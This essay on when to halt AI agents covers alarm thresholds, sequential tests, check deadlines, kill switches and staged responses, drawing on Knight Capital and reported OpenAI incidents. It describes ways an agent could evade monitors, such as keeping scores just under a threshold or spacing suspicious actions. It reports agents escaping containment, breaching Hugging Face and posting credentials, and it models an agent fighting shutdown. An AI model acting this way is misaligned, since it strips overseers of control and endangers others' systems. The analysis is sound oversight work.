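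The company can learn more by running a second detector on every session that the first one flags. Suppose the second detector is just as good and makes its mistakes independently. Of the 10,000 false alarms a year, only about ten would also set off the second detector, while 0.9 of the 0.95 correct alarms would. If both detectors raise an alarm, the chance of real danger is therefore 8.3%. This is above the 5.5% threshold for a company that can't count on noticing a failed suspension, so that company should shut down at once. It is below the 44% threshold for a company that would notice four failures out of five, so that company should suspend the one customer first.

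The second detector is also useful when it stays silent. The probability of danger then falls to about 0.0005%, which is below the threshold for a suspension, so the company can let the customer's agents carry on. According to a National Academies Press text on medical tests, a test is worth doing only if its result can move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In its example, a heart patient has a 98% chance of disease after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. If the doctor would treat in both cases, the test doesn't affect treatment. Here, the company's decision can depend on the second detector's result. But if the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes, a second alarm is much weaker evidence of danger.

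OpenAI's experience with its own coding agents gives some idea of real alarm rates. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, at least ten times lower than the false-alarm rate in the example. No real session triggered the highest level of alert.

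The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but the hit rate remains uncertain because the monitor and the employees may have missed the same dangerous sessions.

### How far to trust the numbers

The probability of danger is usually the least certain number in the calculation. If the company has never had a dangerous session, it may not know whether to expect one every ten years or ten a year. After two alarms, this difference is enough to change whether it should shut the system down.

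| Dangerous sessions among 10 million a year | Probability after one alarm | Probability after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 0.00095% | 0.9% |
| One a year | 0.0095% | 8.3% |
| Ten a year | 0.095% | 47% |

If there is one dangerous session every ten years, a single alarm doesn't justify a suspension, and two alarms justify only a suspension. If there are ten dangerous sessions a year, two alarms justify an immediate shutdown, even at the higher threshold of 44%.

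More testing helps, but detecting rare dangers takes a very large number of tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to releasing a model. It imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model would do harm in one test out of 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure before approving it. If it would do harm in one out of 10,000, the regulator needs at least 92,097.

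The loss is hard to estimate too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that developers should base their thresholds for misuse on expected harm, and proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks. It concedes that important numbers for cyberattacks remain uncertain and that data on biological risks are even scarcer.

An error in L matters less if the loss has a rough upper limit. If the company thinks an attack could do anywhere between $500 million and $2 billion of damage, the threshold for shutting down instead of suspending one customer lies between 2.75% and 11%. The company would then know after one alarm that a shutdown was unjustified, though it might still be unsure what to do after two.

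The threshold for shutdown falls as the possible loss grows, and it has no lower limit if the loss is unlimited. Suppose the company thinks an attack could do $1 trillion of damage. It should then suspend a customer's agents if the probability that a session is dangerous exceeds about one in 18 million. But one session in 10 million is dangerous, which is already above that threshold, so the company should suspend every customer's agents before any alarm sounds. This returns to the earlier question of whether to run the system at all.

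*Removable Defects* (2026) gives operators some hope of coping with very large losses. It argues that a loss ten times as large requires a detector that misses one-tenth as many dangers, but that the detector's cost rises only with the logarithm of that improvement. Cutting misses from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would therefore cost about as much as cutting them from one in ten to one in 100. In practice, developers would need examples of catastrophes to train and test such a detector, and the paper acknowledges that a well-run system stops producing them. Developers would have to use simulations, past cases or other people's failures instead.

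The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way whatever the threshold is. An AI system that could predict how its monitor scores each action might keep its scores just below the threshold. If the detector caught 95% of dangerous sessions in tests, the absence of an alarm would make danger about 20 times less likely than before. But if it caught only 10% of dangerous sessions in which the agent was avoiding detection, the absence of an alarm from such an agent would make danger only about a tenth less likely.

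Lowering the threshold could even increase the danger. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that earns a reward and faces a fixed risk of shutdown at each step. The agent can accept the risk or give up some reward to fight its operators. If it values each future reward at 90% of the one before and the risk is 10% per step, it gains from fighting whenever that means giving up less than about 3.7 steps' worth of reward. At a 50% risk, the limit is 7.2 steps. A lower threshold means more shutdowns, which would give such an agent more reason to fight. The model doesn't show that any existing system reasons this way. But for a system that did, the company could not estimate p first and then choose the threshold, because p would depend on the threshold.

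*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing for the worst plausible case, because rare failures can account for most of the harm. Suppose the company has had two alarms and believes only that the probability of danger is between 0.9% and 47%. At 47%, suspending one customer with no chance of a follow-up has an expected cost of about $47 million, compared with less than $10 million for a full shutdown. A company that plans for the worst case should therefore shut down. If the true probability is 0.9%, the shutdown will have cost about $5 million, while the expected cost of a suspension would have been about $1 million.

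That may be a reasonable sacrifice for the added protection, but the answer depends entirely on the highest value in the range, and someone can always argue for a higher one. Dai and colleagues suggest reporting the ordinary result beside the worst-case result, so that managers and regulators can see how much is lost by being more cautious.

### Fixing a budget for false trips

An operator that can't agree on the probabilities or the losses can set a limit on false trips and then catch as many real dangers as possible within it. The idea goes back to *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, a 1933 paper by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They looked for rules of behaviour that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run, without trying to find out whether each separate hypothesis was true.

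Neyman and Pearson compared the two kinds of error in a statistical test to convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. Which is worse depends on the punishment, the danger to the public and people's ethical views. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the errors, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator."

In the running example, the company might allow ten false shutdowns a year, or one per million sessions. Shutting down only when both detectors sound uses up that budget and catches about 90% of dangerous sessions. The company can work this out without knowing L or the base rate. The best way to use the budget is to rank sessions by how much more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it weren't, and to shut down those at the top. The expected-cost rule ranks sessions in the same way, but it stops at the point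 where another shutdown would be expected to do more harm than it prevents, rather than when the permitted false shutdowns run out.

A budget for false shutdowns lets a company avoid pricing things that people may refuse to price. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) observe in *Imbalanced classification* that assigning costs to errors is sometimes "difficult or immoral", and that in many applications even experts can't easily do it. But a budget still implies a judgement about costs. If each false shutdown costs $5 million, a company that allows ten a year has decided that catching nine out of ten dangerous sessions is worth $50 million a year.

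The operator could instead limit the more serious error, which is missing a danger. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes rules that keep the share of missed cases below a set level and then minimise false alarms. This seems better suited to catastrophes, but the operator would struggle to check that it was meeting the limit, because measuring missed dangers requires a good supply of dangerous cases. Its millions of harmless cases help only with measuring false alarms.

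A monitor can be good at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones and still be useless at the false-alarm rate an operator can accept. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity for signs that it is about to do something unsafe. One test used AgentDojo, a set of tasks containing hidden instructions meant to divert an AI agent from its job. Given one unsafe attempt and one safe attempt, a monitor scored the unsafe one higher about 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold meant to produce false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the result is only suggestive.

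Gao set the alarm levels of two other monitors to produce false alarms in 10% of cases, but in the test the rates were 18.7% and 20%. An operator could also get more false alarms than it planned for if it set the alarm level using last month's sessions and its customers then started giving the agents different work.

The company also has to decide whether to set its false-alarm budget per check or per session. If a monitor checks a session ten times and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, assuming the checks are independent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence of output sets off an alarm at any point. If the company's losses from false alarms depend on how many sessions are interrupted, it should set the budget per session.

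Finally, it needs enough safe cases to set the alarm level with confidence. An operator needs at least 59 independent safe cases, by Gao's formula, to be 95% confident of keeping false alarms below 5%. It needs about 3,000 for the 0.1% rate in the running example, and about three million for one false shutdown per million sessions. A company with 10 million sessions a year could collect that many, but many might come from the same few customers and so not be independent. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent safe cases, too few even for a 10% limit on false alarms, so the procedure did not set a level.

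Budgets are most useful for small decisions that a company makes thousands of times, such as sending a session to staff for review. The company can then base the limit on how many alarms its staff can handle. If the detector produces 27 alarms a day and the staff can examine only 10 properly, the company needs a stricter alarm threshold, a second detector or more staff, regardless of the expected-cost calculation.

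The expected-cost rule is better suited to shutting down the whole service, because such shutdowns are rare and the reasons differ each time. The rule also lets the company take outside news into account. Suppose another developer reports that agents built on a similar model have begun attacking networks, and the company now thinks danger is 100 times as likely as before. Two alarms would then mean a 90% chance of real danger instead of 8.3%, and the company should shut down immediately, even if it would usually notice a failed suspension. Under a false-trip budget, the company would have no reason to respond differently, because harmless sessions look the same as they did the day before. *Removable Defects* calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes change.

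A budget for false shutdowns can do harm if staff treat it as an allowance. If the company has used up its ten by October, managers may hesitate over an alarm in November, although the danger is no smaller than in January. The company should use the budget to decide how sensitive its detectors should be, and to order a review when false shutdowns exceed it. It should not let anyone use the budget to justify refusing a shutdown that the evidence supports.

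## Deciding how long to check an alarm before stopping

With a trip threshold, an operator can use the evidence it has now to decide whether to shut down. Staff could often get better evidence by checking for another half-hour, but if the danger is real, it would continue in the meantime.

### What a check costs if the danger is real

Take the same company, which sells AI agents that work inside its customers' networks. A full shutdown costs C = $5 million, and an agent that attacks other networks could do L = $1 billion of damage. An alarm has sounded, and staff can check for T minutes to find out for certain whether the danger is real. If it is real, the loss has a probability h of becoming unavoidable in each minute, for example because the agent has spread stolen passwords to places that staff can't reach.

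If the alarm is false, checking first spares the company a needless shutdown, so the expected saving is (1 − p)C. If the danger is real, the company pays for the shutdown either way, but there is a chance of about h × T that the shutdown comes too late. Waiting therefore pays when

p·h·T·L < (1 − p)·C.

For a check of 30 minutes, the limits are:

| Probability that the danger is real | Waiting pays if h is below | Average time until the loss is unavoidable, at that h |
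|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32% a minute | 5 hours |
| 10% | 0.15% a minute | 11 hours |
| 50% | 0.017% a minute | 4 days |
| 90% | 0.0019% a minute | 5 weeks |

If an alarm has a 50% chance of being real, checking it for half an hour is worthwhile only if a real attack would take more than four days, on average, to get past the point where a shutdown helps. The threshold is this high because the loss from an attack that gets past that point is 200 times the loss from a shutdown.

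The same formula gives the longest check worth making. If p is 10% and h is 0.5% a minute, the limit is nine minutes, so staff who need 30 minutes should shut the service down before checking.

The limit also changes during the check. Suppose h is 0.1% a minute and p starts at 10%, which allows 45 minutes. After ten minutes, staff find something that raises p to 50%. They now have five more minutes instead of the remaining 35. Delay becomes riskier as an alarm starts to look serious, which is also when people tend to want more time.

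The company has almost no reason to delay a cheap response. Suspending one customer's agents costs $50,000 and works 90% of the time. At p = 10%, checking for half an hour first is worthwhile only if h is below about 0.0017% a minute, which means the attack would take about six weeks or more to become unstoppable. The company should therefore suspend the agents first and check the alarm while they are off.

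### What 45 minutes cost Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its staff spent about 45 minutes looking for a fault in a system that was still trading. This account is based on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still had an old function that could no longer detect when it had filled an order. On 1 August, that server began sending orders repeatedly, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

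Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in the order router. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Knight had given this account a limit of $2 million but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

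Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, so the technology team tried to diagnose it while it was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began sending bad orders too. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. This rate is rough, because the final figure depended on what Knight got for the unwanted shares, but it can replace h × L in the formula, since each minute added to the loss. Suppose that disconnecting the router would have cost $5 million. With a 10% chance that the fault was real, Knight could have justified checking for up to four and a half minutes. At 50%, it could have justified 30 seconds. The probability was surely higher than 50% by the time an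 account with a $2 million limit was filling up with unexplained shares.

### Stopping the check when the evidence is strong enough

A check of fixed length wastes time if the answer becomes clear early. The statistician Abraham Wald described an alternative in a 1945 paper, *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each observation, the tester updates a running score for how strongly the evidence points to danger. The tester concludes that the danger is real if the score gets high enough, dismisses the alarm if it gets low enough, and otherwise continues the test.

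Suppose that half of a dangerous agent's actions look suspicious, compared with one in ten of a harmless agent's. A suspicious action is then five times as likely to come from a dangerous agent, and the score goes up by ln 5, or 1.61. An action that looks ordinary is 0.56 times as likely, so the score goes down by 0.59. In general, if f₁(x) is the probability of observation x when there is danger and f₀(x) is its probability when there isn't, the score after n observations is

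Sₙ = ln[f₁(x₁)/f₀(x₁)] + … + ln[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)].

Let α be the acceptable chance of stopping a harmless agent and β the acceptable chance of dismissing a dangerous one. Wald's approximate rule is to stop the agent when Sₙ reaches ln[(1 − β)/α] and to dismiss the alarm when Sₙ falls to ln[β/(1 − α)].

If both chances are 1%, these limits are 4.6 and −4.6. Three suspicious actions in a row are enough to stop the agent, and eight ordinary ones in a row to clear it. The test takes about 10 actions on average if the agent is dangerous and about 13 if it is harmless. A test with a fixed number of actions would need 25 to be as accurate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, provided the observations are independent.

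The base rate still matters. If p was 8.3% before the test, as it was after two independent alarms, reaching the upper limit raises p to about 90%. If p was one in 10 million, reaching the same limit raises p only to about one in 100,000.

Wald's test suits an agent that is either dangerous from the start or harmless throughout. If an agent works normally for hours and then turns dangerous, its score could already be so low that the test would take a long time to detect the danger. In the example, 100 harmless actions would lower the score to about −37, and it would then take about 72 dangerous actions to bring it back to zero.

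The British statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with a method for inspecting factory output, now called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). The score can never fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)]).

An alarm sounds when W reaches a chosen level. However long the agent has behaved well, new evidence of danger starts counting at once.

A higher level means fewer false alarms and a longer detection delay. Let g be the average number of observations between false alarms, and D the average amount by which the score rises per observation once the danger has begun. When false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly

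ln(g)/D observations.

In the example, D is about 0.5. Detection takes about 14 observations with one false alarm per 1,000 observations, and about 18 with one per 10,000. Making false alarms ten times rarer always adds ln(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 observations. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that no method can do much better than this when false alarms are very rare.

The extra 4.6 observations take 46 seconds if the monitor checks the agent's actions every ten seconds, but more than two hours if it checks every 30 minutes. A company that monitors often can therefore reduce false alarms with little extra delay. It can also shorten the delay by looking for better evidence, because doubling D halves the delay.

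This only works if the company knows roughly what danger looks like. If fewer than about 27% of a dangerous agent's actions look suspicious, its score tends to fall, just as a harmless agent's does. An agent that spaces out its suspicious actions could then keep operating for a very long time without setting off the alarm.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave staff a fixed 30 minutes to show that an alert is false or else pause the activity. The rule covers the most severe alerts, which page the staff on duty, and the 30 minutes start with the page, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff can also end the experiment themselves before then, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

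The technical report also contains a separate 30-minute goal, for notifying staff, and a plan for what happens if nobody answers.

| Situation | Time limit | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring has brought concerning activity to light | 30 minutes (a goal) | The system notifies staff |
| Staff have received a page about a severe alert | 30 minutes from the page | Staff pause the activity unless they have shown that the alert is false |
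| Staff don't answer the page | "A short period of time" | Software terminates the evaluation (OpenAI was still building this in August) |

Some news coverage confused a rule requiring a pause with an automatic pause. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that unresolved issues "will automatically pause the work", but in August a person still had to pause it. If the person on duty slept through the alert, the activity that the rule was meant to stop would continue.

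The rule is to stop the activity unless someone shows in time that the alarm is false. Its effect depends on the alerts that staff can't settle. Suppose ten of 100 severe alerts are real, and staff can settle 60% of both the real and the false ones within half an hour. That leaves four real dangers and 36 false alarms unsettled. A company that continues by default would let all four dangers go on. Stopping by default would halt them, but the company would also shut down for 36 false alarms. At $5 million each, those shutdowns would cost $180 million, which is worth paying if the four dangers would otherwise do more than $45 million of damage each. Pausing a single training run would presumably cost much less than $5 million.

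A default to stop also shifts the burden of proof from staff who want to pause a valuable training run to those who want to continue it. They must show that the danger isn't real. The standard of proof is high, but a tired or hurried responder can still call an alert false too easily.

The AI's own explanation is weak evidence of whether an alarm is real. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Fortune points out that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company tries to train its models in a way that minimises the chance of their learning to hide their intentions. Even so, staff should check the explanation against what the agent did.

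### Whether half an hour is short enough

The half-hour for checking an alarm is only part of the time between an agent becoming dangerous and staff stopping it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's monitoring as of October. For the company's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents, an AI reviewer checked the work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condensed its notes. OpenAI was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If an agent turned dangerous just after one check, and every later step took as long as OpenAI's limits allowed, about 90 minutes could pass before staff paused it.

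When an OpenAI model got onto the live internet during training in September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But a quick review doesn't guarantee a quick stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed in that incident.

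After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring. According to Business Today, the replay triggered an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents had escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the point where they had breached Hugging Face. Staff could have spent half an hour checking that alert and still had most of that time left. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of incident would be.

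Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, events moved faster. According to OpenAI's timeline, they first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 05:04 they had posted credentials for the company's systems where other agents could use them. If the first alarm had come at 04:38, a responder who took the full 30 minutes to check it would have been four minutes too late to keep the credentials from being posted.

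In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, and questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is adequate given how fast agents act. They argue that an otherwise effective control can fail if monitoring or intervention takes too long. They didn't have the operating data to say how often this would happen at a real company.

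The waiting calculation implies that no single limit can be right for every severe alert. But a fixed limit is simple, because everyone knows it beforehand and nobody has to estimate h during an alert. An operator could keep much of that simplicity with two or three limits, such as five minutes for an agent that has reached outside systems and 30 minutes for one that has only probed its own test environment.

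OpenAI has refined the rule since announcing it. In Fortune's account of 18 August, the rule covered concerning activity in general, but OpenAI's own description eight days later limited it to the most severe alerts. The larger change was to the tools OpenAI uses, with the announcement of Control Room in November. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a monitoring system can ask Control Room to stop a job without waiting for a person. OpenAI had already said in August that it wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

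### Automatic shutdown or human confirmation

The strongest argument for automatic shutdown is that a person may be too slow. If software stops a job as soon as the alarm sounds, there is no half-hour check, and the only delay is Control Room's 35 seconds. In the running example, where p is 8.3% after two alarms, immediate shutdown is better than a 30-minute check if a real attack would take less than about nine hours, on average, to become unstoppable.

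People also make mistakes. If staff wrongly dismiss a real danger with probability m, waiting pays only when

p(hT + m)L < (1 − p)C.

HSE put the typical chance that a process-plant operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm at one in ten. If the AI company's staff failed just as often, then at p = 10% their mistakes alone would cost $10 million on average, while the check would save only $4.5 million in needless shutdowns. The company should then shut the system down automatically, even if the check took no time. If staff failed only one time in 100, HSE's best case, a 30-minute check would be worthwhile as long as h was below about 0.12% a minute.

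Automatic stops work best when the trigger is simple to measure. Knight could have compared the number of orders leaving its router with the number going in, as the SEC pointed out, or blocked new orders when an account passed its limit. It already had automatic stops for certain strategies in one trading group, which shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. An AI company could automatically stop an agent that sends data to a forbidden address or uses a password it was never given. Such a rule is harder to write for an agent that seems to be deceiving its users.

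The best argument for human confirmation is that most alarms are false and a full shutdown is disruptive. After a single alarm in the running example, danger is still too unlikely to justify shutting down the whole service, no matter how fast the danger could grow. A person may also have information that the monitor lacks, such as that a colleague is running a planned test or that stopping now would leave a patient's records half-updated.

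Automation can also turn one mistake into many. A faulty update to the monitor could make every harmless session look dangerous and shut down every customer's agents within a minute. Someone who learned what triggers the monitor could cause the same shutdown on purpose. A person who saw thousands of identical alarms at once would probably suspect the monitor.

OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many false alerts led to a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether automatic stops would halt a few jobs by mistake each year or hundreds.

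Having a person confirm alarms protects against false ones, but it doesn't help when the monitor misses a danger, because a missed danger triggers neither an automatic stop nor a page to staff. Poor detection is therefore a weak reason to keep people in charge, though it is sometimes given as one. Axios reports that Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown, and that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several unknown weaknesses. Testing first is sensible, but human confirmation doesn't make up for the dangers that monitors still miss.

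An operator can combine the two with a timer that shuts the system down unless a person cancels it. OpenAI's plan to terminate evaluations when nobody answers a page works this way. The waiting formula gives the length of the timer, which is about five and a half minutes if p is 8.3% and h is 1% a minute. Staff who know a test is under way can cancel the shutdown in seconds, and if they are asleep the system stops without them. The weakness is that staff may start cancelling without looking after a long run of false alarms, so the operator should require a written reason for each cancellation and have someone else check a sample of them.

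## Staging the responses from restriction to full shutdown

So far, the company in the running example has been able to either suspend one customer's agents or shut down the whole service. A real operator has more options, and can start with a small restriction and move to a larger one if that fails.

### Nine responses, from watching to cutting the power

| Response | When to use it | What it stops | What keeps running | Cost of a false alarm | Going back |
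|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record and watch | A weak or unexplained signal | Nothing | Everything | Staff time | Immediate |
| Slow down | An unusual burst of activity | Actions above a set rate | The same actions at a lower rate | Late work | Immediate |
| Require approval | The next action could do serious harm | Risky actions that nobody has approved | Routine actions | Staff time and waiting | Immediate |
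| Withdraw tools or credentials | The task doesn't explain how the agent is using its access | Whatever needs that access | Work with other tools | Unfinished tasks | Minutes, once staff issue new credentials |
| Pause a session | Several suspicious actions in one session | That session | Other sessions, and programs the session has started | One customer's work | Easy if the software saved the session |
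| Hand over to a backup | Nobody trusts the system, but its job must go on | The system's control of the job | The job | Poorer work and handover errors | Harder, because staff may have to merge two sets of records |
| Halt a class of workloads | The same behaviour appears in many sessions | All work of one kind | Other kinds of work | Many customers' work, or a research programme | Days or weeks |
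| Withdraw a model | The fault seems to lie in the model itself | Every request to that model | Other models, and copies held elsewhere | The whole service | Days or weeks |
| Cut computing power | Stops in software fail, or staff can't trust them | Everything on that hardware | Work on other hardware | Harmless work on the same machines | Slow, with unsaved work lost |

Pausing a session, or any milder response, can serve as a primary response. For most companies, halting a class of workloads, withdrawing a model and cutting the power are fallback shutdowns. The responses are only roughly ordered by how disruptive they are, and another operator might reasonably change the order. For example, a hospital with a good paper system might switch to paper before asking busy doctors to approve every action.

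Slowing an agent down gives staff more time to check. In the earlier case, where the company had only nine minutes to check, cutting the agent to a tenth of its normal speed would allow 90 minutes, provided the danger also grew a tenth as fast. Slowing the agent doesn't help when a single action can do the damage, such as publishing a stolen password.

Pausing a whole class of AI workloads can be much quicker than resuming them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a more limited way of running code and assessed workloads one by one. About a month after the break-in came to light, a significant number of workloads were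 still waiting for safer environments. Such a pause can also delay the research that would make the system safer, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new environments.

OpenAI also took a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised the company for doing this even though it hindered its own work somewhat, but warned against fixing one symptom after another while the underlying problem remains. If an operator keeps pausing sessions for the same reason, that is a reason to take a larger step.

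### What an extra stage adds

A middle stage lets the company act earlier and shut down less often. Suppose the company has four possible responses to an attack that could do $1 billion of damage, but can choose only one, with no chance to follow up.

| Response | Cost | Chance that it works | Best when the probability of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval for risky actions | $2,000 | 50% | 0.0004% to 0.012% |
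| Suspend one customer's agents | $50,000 | 90% | 0.012% to 1.4% |
| Halt all agents that can change network settings | $1 million | 97% | 1.4% to 20% |
| Shut down the whole service | $5 million | 99% | Above 20% |

As before, each limit is the extra cost of the larger response divided by the extra protection it gives. Without the option to halt just the agents that can change network settings, the company would suspend one customer at any probability of danger up to 5.5% and shut everything down above that. With that option, it moves from the suspension to the halt at 1.4% and to a full shutdown at 20%. After two independent alarms, the probability of danger is 8.3%, so the company halts only those agents.

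Requiring approval changes the response to a single alarm in the same way. After one alarm, the probability of danger is about 0.0095%, which was enough to justify a suspension when approval wasn't an option. Across 10,000 false alarms a year, suspensions cost $500 million and approvals cost $20 million. Approvals prevent less harm ($475 million a year on average instead of $855 million), but they still leave the company $100 million a year better off than suspensions do.

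A stage that adds little protection isn't worth having. If halting the network agents worked only 91% of the time, it would be better than a suspension only above 9.5%, but a full shutdown would be better than the halt from 5%, so the company would never use the halt. Any stage that staff haven't tested may have the same problem.

### When to move up

The operator should choose the first response based on the severity of the incident. An agent that reads a file it didn't need might only require monitoring, while one that uses another customer's password should lose its access at once. The operator should write down which first response applies to each kind of incident before any alarm sounds.

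A moderate signal that persists deserves a larger response than one that comes and goes. Dai and colleagues propose narrowing the actions a system may take when a measurement crosses its limit, reverting to a conservative policy if the breach persists, and requiring human authorisation if the risk stays high. They want the system to log the trigger, the action and the reason each time.

Waiting for a warning to persist delays the response, however. Suppose a monitor checks an agent every minute and wrongly flags a harmless one on 5% of checks. Requiring three flags in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to about one in 8,000 for any three consecutive checks, provided the mistakes are independent. But if the monitor flags a dangerous agent on 80% of checks, the average time to trigger a response rises from just over one minute to nearly five.

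The operator should also move to the next stage when the current response has failed, and needs a deadline for deciding whether it has. If a command should stop a job within 35 seconds and the job is still producing output after a minute, staff should take the next step without first finding out why. They should do the same if they can't tell whether the job has stopped.

A failed response can also be strong evidence that the danger is real. Suppose one dangerous agent in ten keeps acting after a suspension, while only one harmless agent in 1,000 does so, because of a software fault. If the probability of danger was 8.3% before the suspension, it rises to about 90% when the agent keeps acting. The company should then shut down the whole service, because the danger is probably real and suspending the agent hasn't worked.

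Some dangers leave no time to work through the stages. If staff spend ten minutes each on approval, suspension and a partial halt, the full shutdown comes after half an hour. If the loss has a 1% chance of becoming unavoidable each minute, there is a 26% chance that the shutdown comes too late. The operator should therefore list events that immediately trigger a large-scale stop, such as an agent copying a model outside the company or disabling its own monitor. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives an example from OpenAI, which trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

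### Why stepping down needs a lower level

If an operator halts agents when the estimated danger rises above 5% and restarts them when it falls below 5%, the agents will keep stopping and starting while the estimate fluctuates around 5%. Each stop or restart interrupts customers and gives staff another chance to make a mistake. A thermostat avoids the same problem by using two thresholds, turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

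The size of the gap depends on what a change costs. Let k be the extra cost per hour of the stricter stage, and b the extra loss to expect per hour in the looser stage if the danger is real. The two stages are equally good when p is k/b. If each change costs S and the operator expects to stay in the new stage for H hours, it should

step up when p > (k + S/H)/b, and step down when p < (k − S/H)/b.

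With k at $100,000 and b at $2 million, the two stages are equally good at 5%. If a change costs $150,000 and lasts four hours, the operator should move to the stricter stage at about 6.9% and move back at about 3.1%. An operator that doesn't want to delay the stricter stage can set the upper threshold at 5% and the lower one at about 1.25%, which keeps the same gap.

Another reason to step down slowly is that a suspended agent sets off no alarms, whether or not it was dangerous. Staff therefore need other evidence, such as its earlier actions or a test in an isolated environment, before they let it resume work. The operator should also set a minimum time in the stricter stage, so that one reassuring reading doesn't end it.

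### OpenAI's severity levels and its alerts to customers

OpenAI announced in August that it would use three levels of response to misalignment found during reinforcement learning. The most serious behaviour calls for immediate containment, while less serious problems call for a fix either during the training run or before the next one. The company was still developing a wider framework to match behaviours with responses. Its examples of possible triggers were attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and getting past another company's security.

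It was also building tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. This helps when staff know only part of what is wrong. If agents on one test are misbehaving, staff can halt that test without identifying every agent involved. They can also halt one type of agent that misbehaves on many tests and let the others continue.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding a model back is usually less disruptive than withdrawing it later, because customers don't yet depend on it.

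OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build their own agents on its models, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can block a conversation. The system runs alongside the agent and doesn't check each action beforehand, so a harmful action may be complete before the system blocks the conversation.

Whether the system can stop a conversation depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. With some connections, OpenAI can recognise and block a new request that continues an earlier conversation. With others, it can alert the customer but doesn't stop the conversation automatically. The monitoring doesn't cover Chat Completions, an older interface.

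When an alert marks a request as paused, OpenAI has registered a block. OpenAI warns that this doesn't confirm that execution has stopped, and that a block doesn't undo earlier actions. If the agent has already told the customer's software to delete 10,000 files, the deletion may continue. The customer has to stop sending further actions and check its own records to see what happened.

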